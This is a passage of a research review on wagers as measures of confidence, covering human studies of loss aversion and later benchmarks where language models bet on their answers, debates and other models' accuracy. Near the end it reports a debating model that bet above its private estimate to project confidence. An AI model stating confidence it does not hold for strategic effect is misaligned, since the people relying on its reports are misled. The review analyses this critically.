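They offer the rate of betting errors as further support. Participants bet high on an error or low on a correct answer in 45% of trials with a £10 stake and 34% with a £1 stake. But a stricter criterion alone can raise this rate, because a cautious bettor bets low on more of her correct answers. In the model, the rate rises from 46% to 50% for the participant with 70% accuracy, even though her sensitivity hardly changes.

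The statistical evidence is mixed too. The general test of whether the effect of stake size on sensitivity varied with visibility was not significant. The researchers noticed a downward trend at the lowest visibility, and a narrower test for a straight-line trend was significant (p = 0.012). When they examined the least visible strings separately, larger stakes lowered sensitivity for both words and non-words. These results make the fall in sensitivity plausible, but an experiment designed to look for it needs to confirm it.

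The cause is uncertain. The prospect of winning or losing £10 might distract people from judging their own performance, and other researchers have found that large rewards can make people perform worse. But Fleming and Dolan point out that such a distraction should also have made participants worse at recognising words, and it did not.

Dienes and Seth found something similar with much smaller stakes. Their students bet one or two sweets on each judgement about a letter string. Among the 30 who also answered the lottery-ticket questions, more risk-averse students had a lower wagering d′ (the correlation was 0.52) and were less accurate when they bet high. A stricter criterion should have the opposite effect on accuracy, since people who bet high only on their surest answers should be right more often on those bets. Dienes and Seth suggest that risk-averse people may be most anxious when they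 place a high bet. A correlation among 30 people can't establish that risk aversion lowered sensitivity, but it is another reason to doubt that cautious bettors differ only in their criterion.

Sensitivity can also fall for reasons unrelated to money. In *Paradoxical Interaction between Ocular Activity, Perception, and Decision Confidence*, Schurger and two colleagues had students identify faint drawings of faces and houses and then bet 5 or 20 cents. When the students' gaze was less steady, they identified the drawings more accurately, but their high bets were a poorer guide to which answers were correct. A change in their overall willingness to bet high could not explain this. The finding is tentative because only seven students contributed eye-tracking data. If it holds, people can get worse at judging their answers while getting more of them right.

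### Penalties on a school test

Higham (2007), in *No Special K!*, had already studied how penalties change people's criteria for answering. His participants answered questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, and could leave questions blank. He deducted either 0.25 or 4 points for each error. He also collected their best guesses for the blank questions to check whether they had withheld correct answers.

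The larger penalty lowered test scores, and Higham traced the reduction to a stricter criterion. Fleming and Dolan cite this as a parallel to their own results, but the best threshold in the word experiment was 50% throughout, while in Higham's test it rose with the penalty. If a correct answer earns one point, the break-even confidence for answering is 20% with the small penalty and 80% with the large one, so even test-takers with no loss aversion should leave more questions blank when the penalty is large. With λ = 2.25, the thresholds would be 36% and 90%. Only a shift beyond the best threshold would suggest loss aversion.

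Test-takers seem to be too cautious. A University of Southampton summary of Higham's research reports that people set too strict a criterion for giving answers and so score lower than they could. It attributes this to underconfidence. Loss aversion would lead people to leave the same questions blank, so we can't tell from the blanks alone which explanation is right. Leaving a question blank is also abstaining rather than placing a low stake on an answer.

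In his second experiment, Higham also asked for confidence ratings. Two normal curves of equal width, one for correct answers and one for errors, described test performance well. The usual penalty for wrong answers is based on a simpler model, in which a person either knows the answer or guesses, and that model did not fit. His result supports using d′ for such tests. It gives less support for using d′ with wagers on faint stimuli, because the confidence curves in the word experiment's model are not normal curves of equal width.

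### What follows for GY's 48%

Under the model, GY might have been aware and still staked high on only 48% of his correct trials. Even if a bettor with GY's 70% accuracy could use all the sensory evidence when choosing between 50p and £1, she would stake high on only 42% of her correct answers with the illustrative exponents and a loss weight of 2.74. With a loss weight of 2.44, which is within the range estimated for the 13 participants, she would match GY's 48%.

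The calculation means that GY's hit rate is compatible with either no awareness or moderate confidence combined with an ordinary dislike of losing. It doesn't establish that he was aware of anything, because nobody has measured his loss weight in this way and the model's assumption of an unbiased yes-or-no answer may not hold for him.

GY's bets on stimuli that he consciously saw are stronger evidence, because they can be compared with the same man's bets on stimuli in his blind field. If his loss aversion was constant, it can't explain why he bet high on the stimuli he saw and indifferently on the others. A difference in confidence can explain it, even if his confidence in the blind field was above zero, as long as it was more often below his threshold for betting high.

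Fleming and Dolan suggest that d′ might be more convincing evidence that GY was unaware. But they warn that larger stakes appeared to reduce d′ for barely visible stimuli, which awareness researchers often use. They also warn that some payoffs can produce a d′ that suggests a lack of awareness even when the bettor is aware.

### How far does the result extend?

The experiment collected more than a thousand bets from each of its 13 participants. That is enough to describe these individuals in detail, but 13 people are too few to show how strongly stakes affect people in general. The experiment also used only one task, and letter strings are not ideal for this model because some words are easier to read than others. That ease may raise confidence in a way that a single scale of evidence doesn't capture.

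The model comparison supports adding a loss weight, but it shows less than the large difference in fit suggests. The researchers allowed only utility functions in which losses curve less than gains, because a symmetric function predicts no effect of stake size. Since both versions they compared had this feature, the comparison doesn't test whether unequal curvature made people more cautious at £10. Someone who simply thought £10 was too much to risk in a laboratory would bet similarly, and the model would still describe those bets with r, t and s.

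A high loss weight might reflect a habit of betting cautiously rather than a dislike of losses. Zhao, Walasek and Bhatia, in *Why do people reject mixed gambles?*, consider whether people lean towards rejecting a gamble before they weigh its gains and losses. A bettor with a similar habit of choosing the low stake would appear to have a high s, since the model has no separate term for the habit. This would explain caution at every stake, but it would explain the greater caution at £10 only if the habit grew stronger with the stake.

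Measuring each person's attitude to risk in a separate task may not solve the problem. *The role of risk aversion in non-conscious decision making* measured participants' risk aversion independently of the Iowa gambling task and used it to predict their wagers in that task. Risk aversion accounted for only part of the gap between choosing well and betting well. Participants' risk aversion on the separate measure was also unrelated to the risk aversion they showed in the gambling task. Correcting someone's wagers with a λ taken from a lottery questionnaire might therefore correct them by the wrong amount.

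Loss aversion may also vary with what a person knows. In *Moderating Loss Aversion*, Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020) reject some researchers' doubts that it exists at all. In five samples totaling 17,720 people, they found less loss aversion among those with more knowledge and experience of the domain in question. If the same holds for wagers, experts will bet more than novices both because they are right more often and because they mind losing less. An experimenter who compared only how often the two groups bet high would attribute the whole difference to confidence.

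## Can the distortion be removed from human wagers, or do confidence ratings do better?

The simplest way to keep loss aversion out of a bet is to make losing impossible. Dienes and Seth's method, which they call no-loss gambling, does this with cards instead of the coin flip that Schurger and Sher had proposed.

### A bet on an answer or a card

Thirty students at the University of Sussex did a version of the artificial grammar task, with 60 new strings of letters to judge. After each judgement, the student shuffled two face-down cards, one marked "SWEET" and the other "NO SWEET", and picked one. She then bet on either her judgement or the card. A bet on her judgement won a sweet if the judgement was right, and a bet on the card won a sweet if the card was marked "SWEET". She lost nothing if her bet failed.

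The card wins half the time, so she does better betting on her judgement whenever she is more than 50% sure of it. As with probability matching, her λ makes no difference, because both bets have the same two possible outcomes.

The researchers told students to bet on the card if they thought it didn't matter which they chose. The students did so on 28% of trials, and 58% of their judgements on those trials were correct. They would therefore have won more sweets by betting on their own judgements, and by the guessing criterion they had some unconscious knowledge of the rules.

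Two other groups did the same letter task. One group staked one or two sweets on each judgement and could lose them. The other group said whether they were guessing or sure to some degree, where guessing meant they could just as well have flipped a coin.

| | Ordinary wager | Verbal confidence | No-loss gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Correct judgements | 65% | 67% | 71% |
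| Low-confidence responses | 63% | 46% | 28% |
| Accuracy gap between high and low confidence | 10.5 points | 15.2 points | 17 points |

The first two groups performed about equally well, but students were much more willing to say they were sure than to bet the second sweet. Loss aversion would produce this difference.

Ordinary wagers were also no better than verbal ratings at separating right judgements from wrong ones. The accuracy gap was smaller for wagers, though not significantly, and the 95% confidence interval allows wagers an advantage of at most two points. Risk-averse students had a lower wagering d′, as the previous section described, but Dienes and Seth found no such relation among the 20 students who gave verbal ratings and also answered the lottery questions. The two correlations differed significantly.

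The evidence that no-loss gambling escapes risk aversion is weaker. The correlation with the accuracy gap was 0.04 for no-loss gambling, with a reported confidence interval of −0.03 to 0.11. For 30 people, the standard formula gives an interval of about −0.32 to 0.39, which is wide enough to include a moderate effect. The correlation for ordinary wagers was 0.32, but with 30 people in each group, the difference between the two correlations is not significant. The no-loss group had also learned the rules better, which may explain some of its confidence. The main reason to trust the method is the argument from its payoffs.

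No-loss gambling gives little detail about confidence. On a yes-or-no question, someone who is 51% sure and someone who is 95% sure should both bet on their answers. The experimenter can raise the threshold by increasing the share of winning cards. If two out of three cards win, a person should bet on her answer only if she is more than 67% sure. Offering several such choices would narrow down her confidence, as probability matching does, but each choice takes time, and people don't always understand random draws.

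### Wagers and ratings for faint shapes

In *Measuring consciousness: Is one measure better than the other?* (2010), Kristian Sandberg, Bert Timmermans and colleagues compared wagers with two kinds of rating. They showed 36 people a circle, square, diamond or triangle for 16 to 192 milliseconds, covered it with a masking figure, and asked which shape it had been. Each person completed 336 trials after practice.

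The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 12, and each group used a different four-point scale after answering. The first group used the Perceptual Awareness Scale to rate how clearly they had experienced the shape, from "no experience" to "a clear experience". The second rated their confidence in the answer, from "not confident at all" to "very confident". The third staked €5, €10, €15 or €20 of imaginary money.

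| Scale | Accuracy at the lowest point (chance is 25%) | Increase in the odds of being correct for each step up |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual awareness | 27.9% | 6.3 times |
| Confidence | 36.6% | 3.8 times |
| Wager | 42.0% | 3.9 times |

People who staked only €5 were right far more often than chance. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that wagering was the worst of the three measures at revealing what people knew, and suggest that participants were reluctant to risk their stake even though the money was imaginary.

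Wagers and confidence ratings performed more similarly than that conclusion implies. A step up the wagering scale predicted accuracy about as well as a step up the confidence scale. Accuracy at the lowest point depends on how readily people choose that point, and the wagering group chose it more often than the others. If they staked €5 on both guesses and moderately confident answers, their accuracy at €5 would be high even if they knew which answers were more likely to be right. The test of this difference in accuracy also pooled all the trials in each group, so a few unusually cautious people among the 12 could have affected the result.

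Participants rarely staked €10 or €15, which fits the all-or-nothing strategy that a linear payoff rewards. But the confidence group also favoured the ends of its scale, so the payoff may not be the only cause.

Dienes and Seth favour verbal confidence and no-loss gambling, whereas Overgaard, Timmermans and colleagues (2010) replied that wagers and confidence ratings are both less suited to measuring consciousness than direct reports of experience. The awareness scale used for such reports is a poor measure of confidence, however well it predicts accuracy, because a person might clearly see a corner without knowing whether it belonged to a square or a diamond.

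Wagers are even harder to interpret when a good decision can turn out badly. In the Oxford group's card game, players could know that a deck paid in the long run and still expect the next card to lose. A low wager might reflect the risk of that card rather than doubt about the choice of deck. In *Don't bet on it!*, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2014) examined wagering as a measure of awareness in decisions under uncertainty.

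### Money shifts confidence ratings too

Confidence ratings avoid the stake, but rewards can still affect them. In *Two sides of the same coin*, Lebreton, Langdon and colleagues (2018) tested this in four experiments with 24, 21, 35 and 24 participants. On each trial, people saw two striped patches and chose the one with the higher contrast. After they chose, the screen showed whether they could win money, lose money or neither. They then rated their confidence from 50% to 100%.

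The researchers used probability matching to decide the outcome, so an honest rating gave people the best chance of winning the money or keeping it, whatever their λ. Because the stake appeared after the choice, it couldn't change how well people saw the patches.

In the first experiment, people's confidence ratings nevertheless rose by about two percentage points for each euro as the stake went from losing €1 to winning €1, while their accuracy stayed the same. They were already overconfident by about 11 points when no money was at stake, so the chance of winning made their calibration worse. The chance of losing improved it, but this may only be because it lowered confidence in general, which happened to offset their overconfidence. To test this, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with underconfident people.

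The bias did not come from misunderstanding the payment rule. One version of the second experiment paid people for correct choices but not for accurate ratings. Ratings still rose by 1.9 points per euro, compared with 2.5 when they affected the payment.

The fourth experiment used stakes of up to €2. Ratings rose by 0.8 points for each additional euro people could win and fell by 1.2 points for each additional euro they could lose. Lebreton and colleagues link the larger effect of losses to loss aversion. If they are right, losses can affect people's stated confidence more than gains do, even where the payoff gives them no reason to report less. Correcting the payoff for λ would not remove that effect.

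Incentives also helped in the first two experiments, where people's ratings separated correct choices from errors better when €1 depended on them than when no money did. It made no difference whether people could win the euro or lose it. In the last two experiments, every condition involved money, and a larger stake did not make the ratings better at this. Paying for accurate ratings may therefore help, but there is little reason to pay a lot.

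*Deciphering the effects of incentive motivation on probabilistic judgments* later reported that incentives consistently biased people's ratings in four more perceptual experiments. Salem-Garcia, Massoni and Lebreton (2024), in *Monetary incentives bias confidence judgements less in the absence of choice*, found a smaller bias when people had not made the choice themselves. This matters for post-decision wagers, which people always place on their own decisions.

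The bias in ratings is small compared with how much loss aversion can distort a wager. In the first experiment, changing the possible outcome from a loss of €1 to a gain of €1 shifted confidence by about four points. A λ of 2.25 lowers the quadratic wager of someone who is 80% sure by 16 points, to 0.64. For an adult who understands the question, a confidence rating is the better measure, preferably with no gain or loss on display.

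### Measuring λ and correcting for it

An experimenter who wants to keep the wager could instead measure each person's λ in a separate task and correct her stakes. For the quadratic wager, the experimenter multiplies the odds implied by the stake by λ:

p/(1 − p) = λ × w/(1 − w).

For λ = 2.25, this turns a stake of 0.64 back into a confidence of 80%. When the bettor chooses between two stakes, the experimenter can correct only the threshold, and learns only whether the bettor's confidence is above or below it.

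The answer depends heavily on λ, and researchers disagree about its size. The standard value of 2.25 comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of prospect theory. A meta-analytic average is lower, near 1.96. *The Psychological and Neural Basis of Loss Aversion* (Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge, 2019) lists human estimates between 1.2 and 2.5. Two studies, each with 30 young adults, estimated λ at 1.3 and 1.4, while the estimate for 25,189 people who played for points in a smartphone app was 1.9. The table applies several values to the same stake of 0.64.

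| Assumed λ | Break-even confidence for an even bet | Confidence inferred from a stake of 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 64% |
| 1.3 | 57% | 70% |
| 1.96 | 66% | 78% |
| 2.25 | 69% | 80% |

Using 2.25 instead of 1.96 changes the inferred confidence by only two points. Variation between people matters more, so applying a population average to everyone would still leave large errors for some.

Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge argue that λ is stable over time within each person, which would be a reason to measure it for each person. But they also report that it tends to be higher for larger stakes in one-off choices, lower among experienced people, and different in different settings. They claim that someone more loss-averse than others in one setting will remain so in another. If so, an experimenter could rank bettors by λ, but the correction needs its actual value for the wager in question.

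The form of the question can also change the estimate of loss aversion. In *Measurement-induced focusing and the magnitude of loss aversion*, Harinck, Van Beest and colleagues (2012) asked people to complete a coin-toss gamble so that they would only just accept it. In one format, people read the possible gain and filled in the largest loss they would risk. In the other, they read the possible loss and filled in the smallest gain they would require. The researchers measured loss aversion as the gain divided by the loss.

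In their first study, 34 people completed imaginary gambles in both formats. The average ratio was 3.15 when participants filled in the loss and 2.17 when they filled in the gain. A ratio of 3.15 would raise the inferred confidence for a stake of 0.64 to 85%. The medians were nearly identical, at 2.00 and 1.98, so a minority with very high ratios accounts for most of the difference between the averages.

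The second study used a real gamble for one student drawn from each class, and the two formats gave very different results. Among the 12 people analysed in each group, the median ratio was 1.80 for those who filled in the gain and 29.17 for those who filled in the loss, which means risking about €1.70 for a chance to win €50. But the researchers carried out the gamble on whatever terms the chosen student had written down, so students could gain by asking for better terms than they would really have accepted, and the extreme ratios may partly reflect this bargaining.

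Harinck and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that the ratio was about 1 for stakes of €1 and about 2 for stakes of €50. A λ measured with €50 gambles could therefore overcorrect wagers of a euro or less. Estimates of λ also depend on the model. Fleming and Dolan let gains and losses have different curves, whereas Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge define λ using the same curve for both, so an experimenter can't simply use a λ from one model in the other.

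A separate measurement of λ is most defensible if it uses the same currency, stake sizes and format as the wagers. Even then, it may not match how people behave in the main task, as happened with the separate measure of risk aversion in the Iowa gambling study. Removing the loss from the bet avoids the need to estimate λ.

### Young children and animals

The case for wagers is stronger where verbal ratings are unavailable. A three-year-old may not understand what "confident" means, and a monkey can't give a verbal rating at all. In Ruffman and colleagues' experiment, as Dienes and Seth describe it, children could adjust their bets to known probabilities, but their bets on a story character did not reflect whether their answers were right. The first result suggests that the children understood how to bet, which makes the second more informative.

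Other researchers trained rhesus monkeys to wager tokens on perceptual and memory judgements. The monkeys were more accurate when they wagered more, but were still well above chance at the lowest wager. Unconscious knowledge or loss aversion could explain this accuracy at low wagers. A study of six capuchin monkeys, listed by Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge, found loss aversion for fruit, with an estimated λ of 2.7.

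Wagers can also reflect training rather than confidence. A monkey that has lost tokens on faint images may learn to bet low whenever an image is faint, without judging its own answer. Dienes and Seth point out that even simple machine-learning algorithms can learn to wager advantageously. Experimenters can test for this by switching to a new task in which the old cues no longer predict errors. They could also use no-loss gambling, which Dienes and Seth consider suitable in principle for children and animals. Language models can state their confidence in words or numbers, so wagering needs a different justification for them than for animals.

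## Do the points a language model stakes track whether its answer is right?

In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) asked 16 language models from eight developers to answer questions and then bet on each answer in the same reply. The benchmark has 5,000 multiple-choice questions in eight subjects, including arithmetic, logic and social reasoning. The model bets from 1 to 10 points, which it gains if its answer is correct and loses if it is wrong. Wang also put the questions to the models in other formats, each in a new conversation, including one with no instructions beyond the question itself.

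The model gives its bet after its answer, but it reads the betting instructions before writing either, so the prospect of betting can change the answer as well as the stake. In Fleming and Dolan's experiment, accuracy was the same at every stake. Wang's models were more accurate with the betting prompt than with the plain one, which makes their bets harder to interpret.

### Reading a bet as a probability

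To measure calibration, Wang rescales the bets to run from 0 to 1 and treats the result as a probability, so a bet of 7 counts as roughly 70%. Wang then sorts the answers into ten groups by implied probability and compares each group's average probability with its share of correct answers. The average of these differences, called the expected calibration error, ranged from 0.083 for the best-calibrated model to 0.526 for the worst, or about 8 to 53 percentage points.

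Those figures would be informative if the models used the bets as ratings, but under this linear payoff, a bettor who maximises expected points stakes 10 at any confidence above 50%. Suppose three models each get 60% of their answers right and correctly assign every answer a 60% chance of being correct. The first maximises expected points, the second does the same but weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains (a loss aversion of λ = 2.25), and the third treats the bet as a rating out of ten.

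| Model's approach | Bet | Read as | Calibration error | Brier score | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected points | 10 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.0 points |
| Weights losses by 2.25 | 1 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.2 points |
| Uses the bet as a rating | 6 | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 1.2 points |

All three models have exact estimates of their chances of being right, yet their calibration errors cover almost the whole range that Wang reports. The model that plays the betting game best appears badly calibrated, and the one with no calibration error misses out on 40% of its possible winnings. Calibration error also ignores direction, so it can't distinguish a model that bets too much from one that bets too little because of loss aversion.

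The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the implied probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Wang's models did worse, averaging 0.315. Wang acknowledges that the linear payoff isn't a proper scoring rule and offers the Brier score, which is one, as a remedy. But a proper rule encourages honest reports only if the bets are placed under it. These models bet under the linear payoff, so rescoring their bets afterwards doesn't change the incentives they had.

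Neither figure shows whether models bet more on their correct answers than on their errors. The third model in the table is perfectly calibrated but has no metacognitive sensitivity, like Anna, who said 70% for every answer. Wang's tables don't give the average bet on correct and wrong answers, or the hit and false-alarm rates that would answer the question. The dataset's documentation describes the wager as a choice between high and low, but the prompt specifies a number from 1 to 10.

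### The "MIRROR gap" is not overconfidence

Wang claims that all 16 models are overconfident, based on another measure, the "MIRROR gap". To calculate it, Wang takes the absolute difference between a model's accuracy with the betting prompt and its accuracy with the plain prompt in each of the eight subjects, then averages the differences. The average gap was 17.0 percentage points.

This calculation doesn't use the size of the bets, so a model that bet 1 on every answer would have the same gap as one that gave the same answers and bet 10. The gap is also an average of absolute values, so chance differences would make it positive even if the two prompts were equally good at eliciting correct answers. With 625 questions in each subject, chance could produce a gap of around two points, so most of the 17 points must have another cause. But a model isn't overconfident just because it answers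 more questions correctly when it bets.

The gap uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell. With the betting prompt, the overall accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B rose by 8.7 points, from 41.4% to 50.1%, but its gap is 21.2 points. If the subjects carry equal weight, accuracy must have fallen in at least one of them.

Part of the difference may come from how Wang's software reads the answers. The betting prompt requires the model to write its answer after the word "ANSWER", while the plain prompt allows any format. Two models scored 28% with the plain prompt, barely better than guessing among four options, and 44% and 48% with the betting prompt. An audit of 50 items from this experiment found that the software had misread five replies. If it misread free-form replies more often than formatted ones, that would have lowered the plain-prompt scores even if the models'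 answers were equally accurate with both prompts.

The gap is also unstable for some models. Wang repeated part of the experiment with 200 questions and a higher temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. The gap fell from 15 points to 0.2 for Google's Gemma 3 27B but stayed above 10 points for the other four models in this check.

### Does a bet make models more accurate?

Wang ran a control on three models to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the bet. In the new prompt, the model still wrote its answer after "ANSWER", but then gave a confidence rating from 1 to 10 instead of a bet. Wang also removed the sentence about winning and losing points.

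| Accuracy | Plain prompt | Answer and confidence | Answer and bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 52.0% | 62.3% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.4% | 63.0% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5% | 56.6% | 64.8% |
| Average | 56.6% | 60.6% | 70.7% |

Accuracy was higher with the bet than with the confidence rating for all three models, by an average of 10.1 points. Wang concludes that the incentive accounts for 72% of the gap between the plain and betting prompts.

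The comparison doesn't support such an exact figure, because the columns cover different sets of questions. The confidence prompt used all 200 questions in the sample. For the other two prompts, Wang reused earlier results, which existed for only about 125 of those questions per model. If the models were 70.7% accurate on the 125 shared questions with both the betting and confidence prompts, an accuracy of 44% on the other 75 would bring the confidence average down to 60.6%. An accuracy of 44% wouldn't be unusually low for these three models, which in the main experiment averaged 50% with the betting prompt and 38% with the plain one.

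Another reason for doubt is that the same three models were 17 to 21 percentage points more accurate with the plain prompt in the control than in the main experiment, even though both sets of figures come from the same body of earlier results. Such a large difference in all three models is unlikely to be due to chance. The questions with usable earlier results may have been easier.

A better comparison would give both prompts the same questions and compare the points bet with the confidence ratings, as well as comparing the answers. If models rated their confidence in an answer at 8 but bet only 4 points on it, loss aversion would be one possible reason. Wang reports only accuracy for this control, so the results don't show whether models bet less than their stated confidence.

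### Feedback and misleading wording

Other experiments in the benchmark test whether the bets change when they should. In one, Wang gave 15 models feedback on their performance in one subject and then compared their bets on related and unrelated questions. A model that learned from the feedback would bet differently on the two kinds of question. For most models, the difference was close to zero. For three, it was zero to four decimal places, which would happen if they placed the same bet every time.

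Wang also added misleading phrases to questions, such as a remark that the question was trivially easy or extremely hard, or a claim that leading experts agreed on something. Averaged over the ways of measuring confidence, these phrases changed the results by only 2% to 4% of the scale. Wang singles out one exception, Llama 3.1 8B, whose average bet shifted by about 41% of the scale when the prompt invoked experts. Stability alone doesn't show that bets track correctness, since a model that always bets 8 would be perfectly stable whether its answers were right or wrong.

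If bets measured the same thing as the other signs of confidence, they should rank the questions in a similar order. Wang calculated the average correlation among five such signs, including bets, declining to answer and hedging language. The average ranged from −0.06 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.36 for DeepSeek-R1 across eight models, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The eight include Qwen 3 235B, which Wang says elsewhere was left out of the study because every request to it failed, so these correlations need checking.

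The benchmark's main conclusion is that models fail less often when an outside system decides which tasks they may handle alone. That conclusion doesn't depend on the size of the bets. The bets show only that models can follow instructions to bet, and that some models' bets, read as ratings, come fairly close to their accuracy.

### Offering odds instead of choosing a stake

In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) tried a bet that gives a model a better reason to be honest. They tested three 2024 models (OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and Mistral Large 2) on 187 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Each model was asked to offer fair odds that its answer was correct, given that another person could take either side of the bet.

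Offering odds is equivalent to naming a price for a ticket that pays $1 if the answer is correct, and letting the other person either buy the ticket or make the model buy it. Suppose the answer has an 80% chance of being correct. If the model sets the price at 50 cents, the other person buys the ticket and gains 30 cents on average. If it sets the price at 90 cents, the other person makes the model buy the ticket and gains 10 cents on average. The model avoids an expected loss only if it sets the price at 80 cents, which corresponds to odds of 4 to 1.

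Loss aversion doesn't change this price. For a model with probability p, the weighted value of buying is

p(1 − q) − λ(1 − p)q,

and the weighted value of selling is

(1 − p)q − λp(1 − q).

The two sides of the bet are worth the same to the model at q = p, for every λ. At any other price, a well-informed opponent takes the better side and leaves the model with one that is worth less to it. (If the opponent chooses no better than a coin flip would, the model has no reason to prefer one price over another.) So low odds, unlike a small stake, shouldn't be a sign of loss aversion.

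The models often seemed to misunderstand the question. GPT-4o offered odds of 1 to 1 on 55% of its answers, which would mean that it was guessing. When a shorter prompt asked for fair odds, that figure rose to 81%, yet GPT-4o kept 96% of those even-odds answers when asked to reconsider them. GPT-4 Turbo never offered odds above 1 to 1, and Pawitan and Holmes inverted any odds below that level, so that 1 to 4 became 4 to 1. This correction is reasonable on a yes-or-no question, because a model that thinks its answer is probably wrong should give the other one. But it relies on the researchers guessing what the models meant.

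They then counted odds above 2 to 1 as high. The last two columns of the table can be approximated from their published percentages.

| Model | Accuracy at high odds | Accuracy at lower odds | Hit rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 22% | 0.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72% | 63% | 80% | 0.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 70% | 44% | 97% | 0.5 |

Every model was more accurate when it offered higher odds, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o. Mistral Large 2 offered low odds on only about nine answers, too few for its 44% accuracy on them to mean much. Ranking the models by hit rate nearly reverses their ranking by d′. GPT-4o offered high odds on only about a fifth of its correct answers, but its odds separated correct answers from errors best.

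Pawitan and Holmes also collected other measures of confidence for these questions, and GPT-4o's results differed widely between them. Its median token-probability confidence was above 99.5%. It gave 40% of its answers a confidence score of 95 or more out of 100, and about 67% of all its answers were right. Depending on the measure, it seemed almost certain, fairly sure or undecided about the same questions. The odds were still related to the scores. GPT-4o gave a score of at least 95 to 87% of the answers on which it offered high odds, and to 30% of the others.

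Newer models may understand betting odds better, but the 2024 result still shows why experimenters should check that a model understands a bet before they interpret its caution as doubt or loss aversion.

### Bets on winning a debate

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models argue for and against policy proposals. In the main experiment, pairs of different models held 60 debates, each with three speeches per side. After every speech, a debater placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on winning and explained its reasoning. The prompt encouraged the models to think of the bets as dollars.

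The average bet was 72.9 after the opening speech, 77.7 after the rebuttal and 83.3 at the end. Only one side can win, so if the bets are probabilities, the two sides' bets should add up to about 100. By the end they added up to 167 on average, and in 61.7% of debates both sides bet more than 75. When models knew they were debating copies of themselves, their average bet still rose from 64.1 to 75.2. When the prompt also told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average rose from 50.0 to 57.1.

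The payoffs are harder to establish. According to the instructions given to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that the researchers used to compare the debaters' bets with their reasoning, each debater began with 100 tokens, the winner received both bets, and the loser forfeited its own. If the winner gets its own tokens back and takes its opponent's, a larger bet increases a debater's possible loss but not its possible winnings, so the best bet is zero however confident it is. If the winner instead gains the value of both bets on top of its own tokens, the expected payoff is linear in the debater's bet, and the best bet is 100 at any confidence above 50%.

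Under either reading, being 73% sure gives a debater no reason to bet 73, although the instructions told the evaluator that rational bets should roughly match the probability of winning. A loss-averse debater that put its chances at 50% would bet nothing under both readings, so the high bets don't fit such a debater. They look more like confidence ratings labeled as bets.

Gemini 2.0 Flash judged that the bets matched the private reasoning in 94.4% of cases when different models debated, and in 83.5% to 86.2% when models debated themselves. Mismatched bets were usually too high for the reasoning, especially in the self-debates. But the reasoning included a numerical confidence in only about 39% to 52% of cases, so the evaluator often had to interpret phrases such as "slightly better". Gemini 2.0 Flash was also one of the ten debaters. Some agreement is also to be expected because each model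 wrote the reasoning to explain its bet.

The mismatches include clear examples of strategy. One debater thought the result was very close but bet more than 50 to show confidence. Another reasoned that its opponent, a copy of itself, would bet heavily, so it should bet the maximum. Both debaters gave a reason for their bet other than their chance of winning. A model's explanation may not describe what produced the number, but these examples make it risky to assume that a bet reflects only confidence.

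The debates can't show whether models bet more when they are right, because there is no reliable way to determine who won. A panel of six AI judges was unanimous in only 38.3% of the debates and favoured the opposition in 71.7%. Prasad and Nguyen reasonably rely on the contradictory bets instead. If those bets are ratings, they show overconfidence, but they don't show how well a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

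### Bets on other models' answers

The clearest relation between stake and accuracy comes from a study in which models bet on other models. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) gave six models 100 questions in mathematics and logic. Three other models, Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max, predicted whether each of the six would answer each question correctly. These three saw the question and a short description of each model's abilities, but not its name.

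In the betting condition, a predictor began with 1,000,000 units of an imaginary currency, LLMCoin. It staked between 1 and 100,000 coins on every prediction at even odds, with instructions to finish with as many coins as possible. The questions came in four rounds of 25, with 150 bets per round, and the total staked in a round could not exceed the current bankroll. After each round, the predictor learned which predictions had been right and how many coins it now had. Each of the three predictors did this three times, for a total of 5,400 bets.

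| Stake in coins | Bets | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Only two of the 170 largest bets were wrong, an accuracy of 99%, but these bets make up just 3% of the total, and accuracy barely differs between the two lower categories. If every stake above 10,000 counts as high, the predictors staked high on 47% of their correct predictions and 23% of their wrong ones, for a d′ of about 0.6. The stakes clearly contain information about accuracy, but considerably less than the 99% might suggest.

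Todasco compares Qwen to a bettor following the Kelly rule, but that rule can't explain the range of stakes on its own. A Kelly bettor with confidence p stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of its bankroll. With 1,000,000 coins, it would reach the maximum stake of 100,000 at p = 0.55, so it would stake the same amount whether it was 55% or 99% sure. By the start of the fourth round, the average bankroll was 4.3 million coins, and a Kelly bettor with that much would stake the maximum at any confidence above about 51%.

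Because the total was limited, a predictor couldn't place the maximum bet on all 150 predictions. In the first round, a predictor maximizing its expected winnings would have staked about 100,000 coins on each of the ten predictions it was surest of and one coin on each of the others. A more prudent bettor would spread its coins more widely, but the right stake on one prediction would still depend on its confidence in the other 149. A predictor that stakes 20,000 coins on one prediction and 500 on another in the same round is probably surer of the first, but the 20,000 can't be converted into a probability without knowing the other bets and the strategy behind them.

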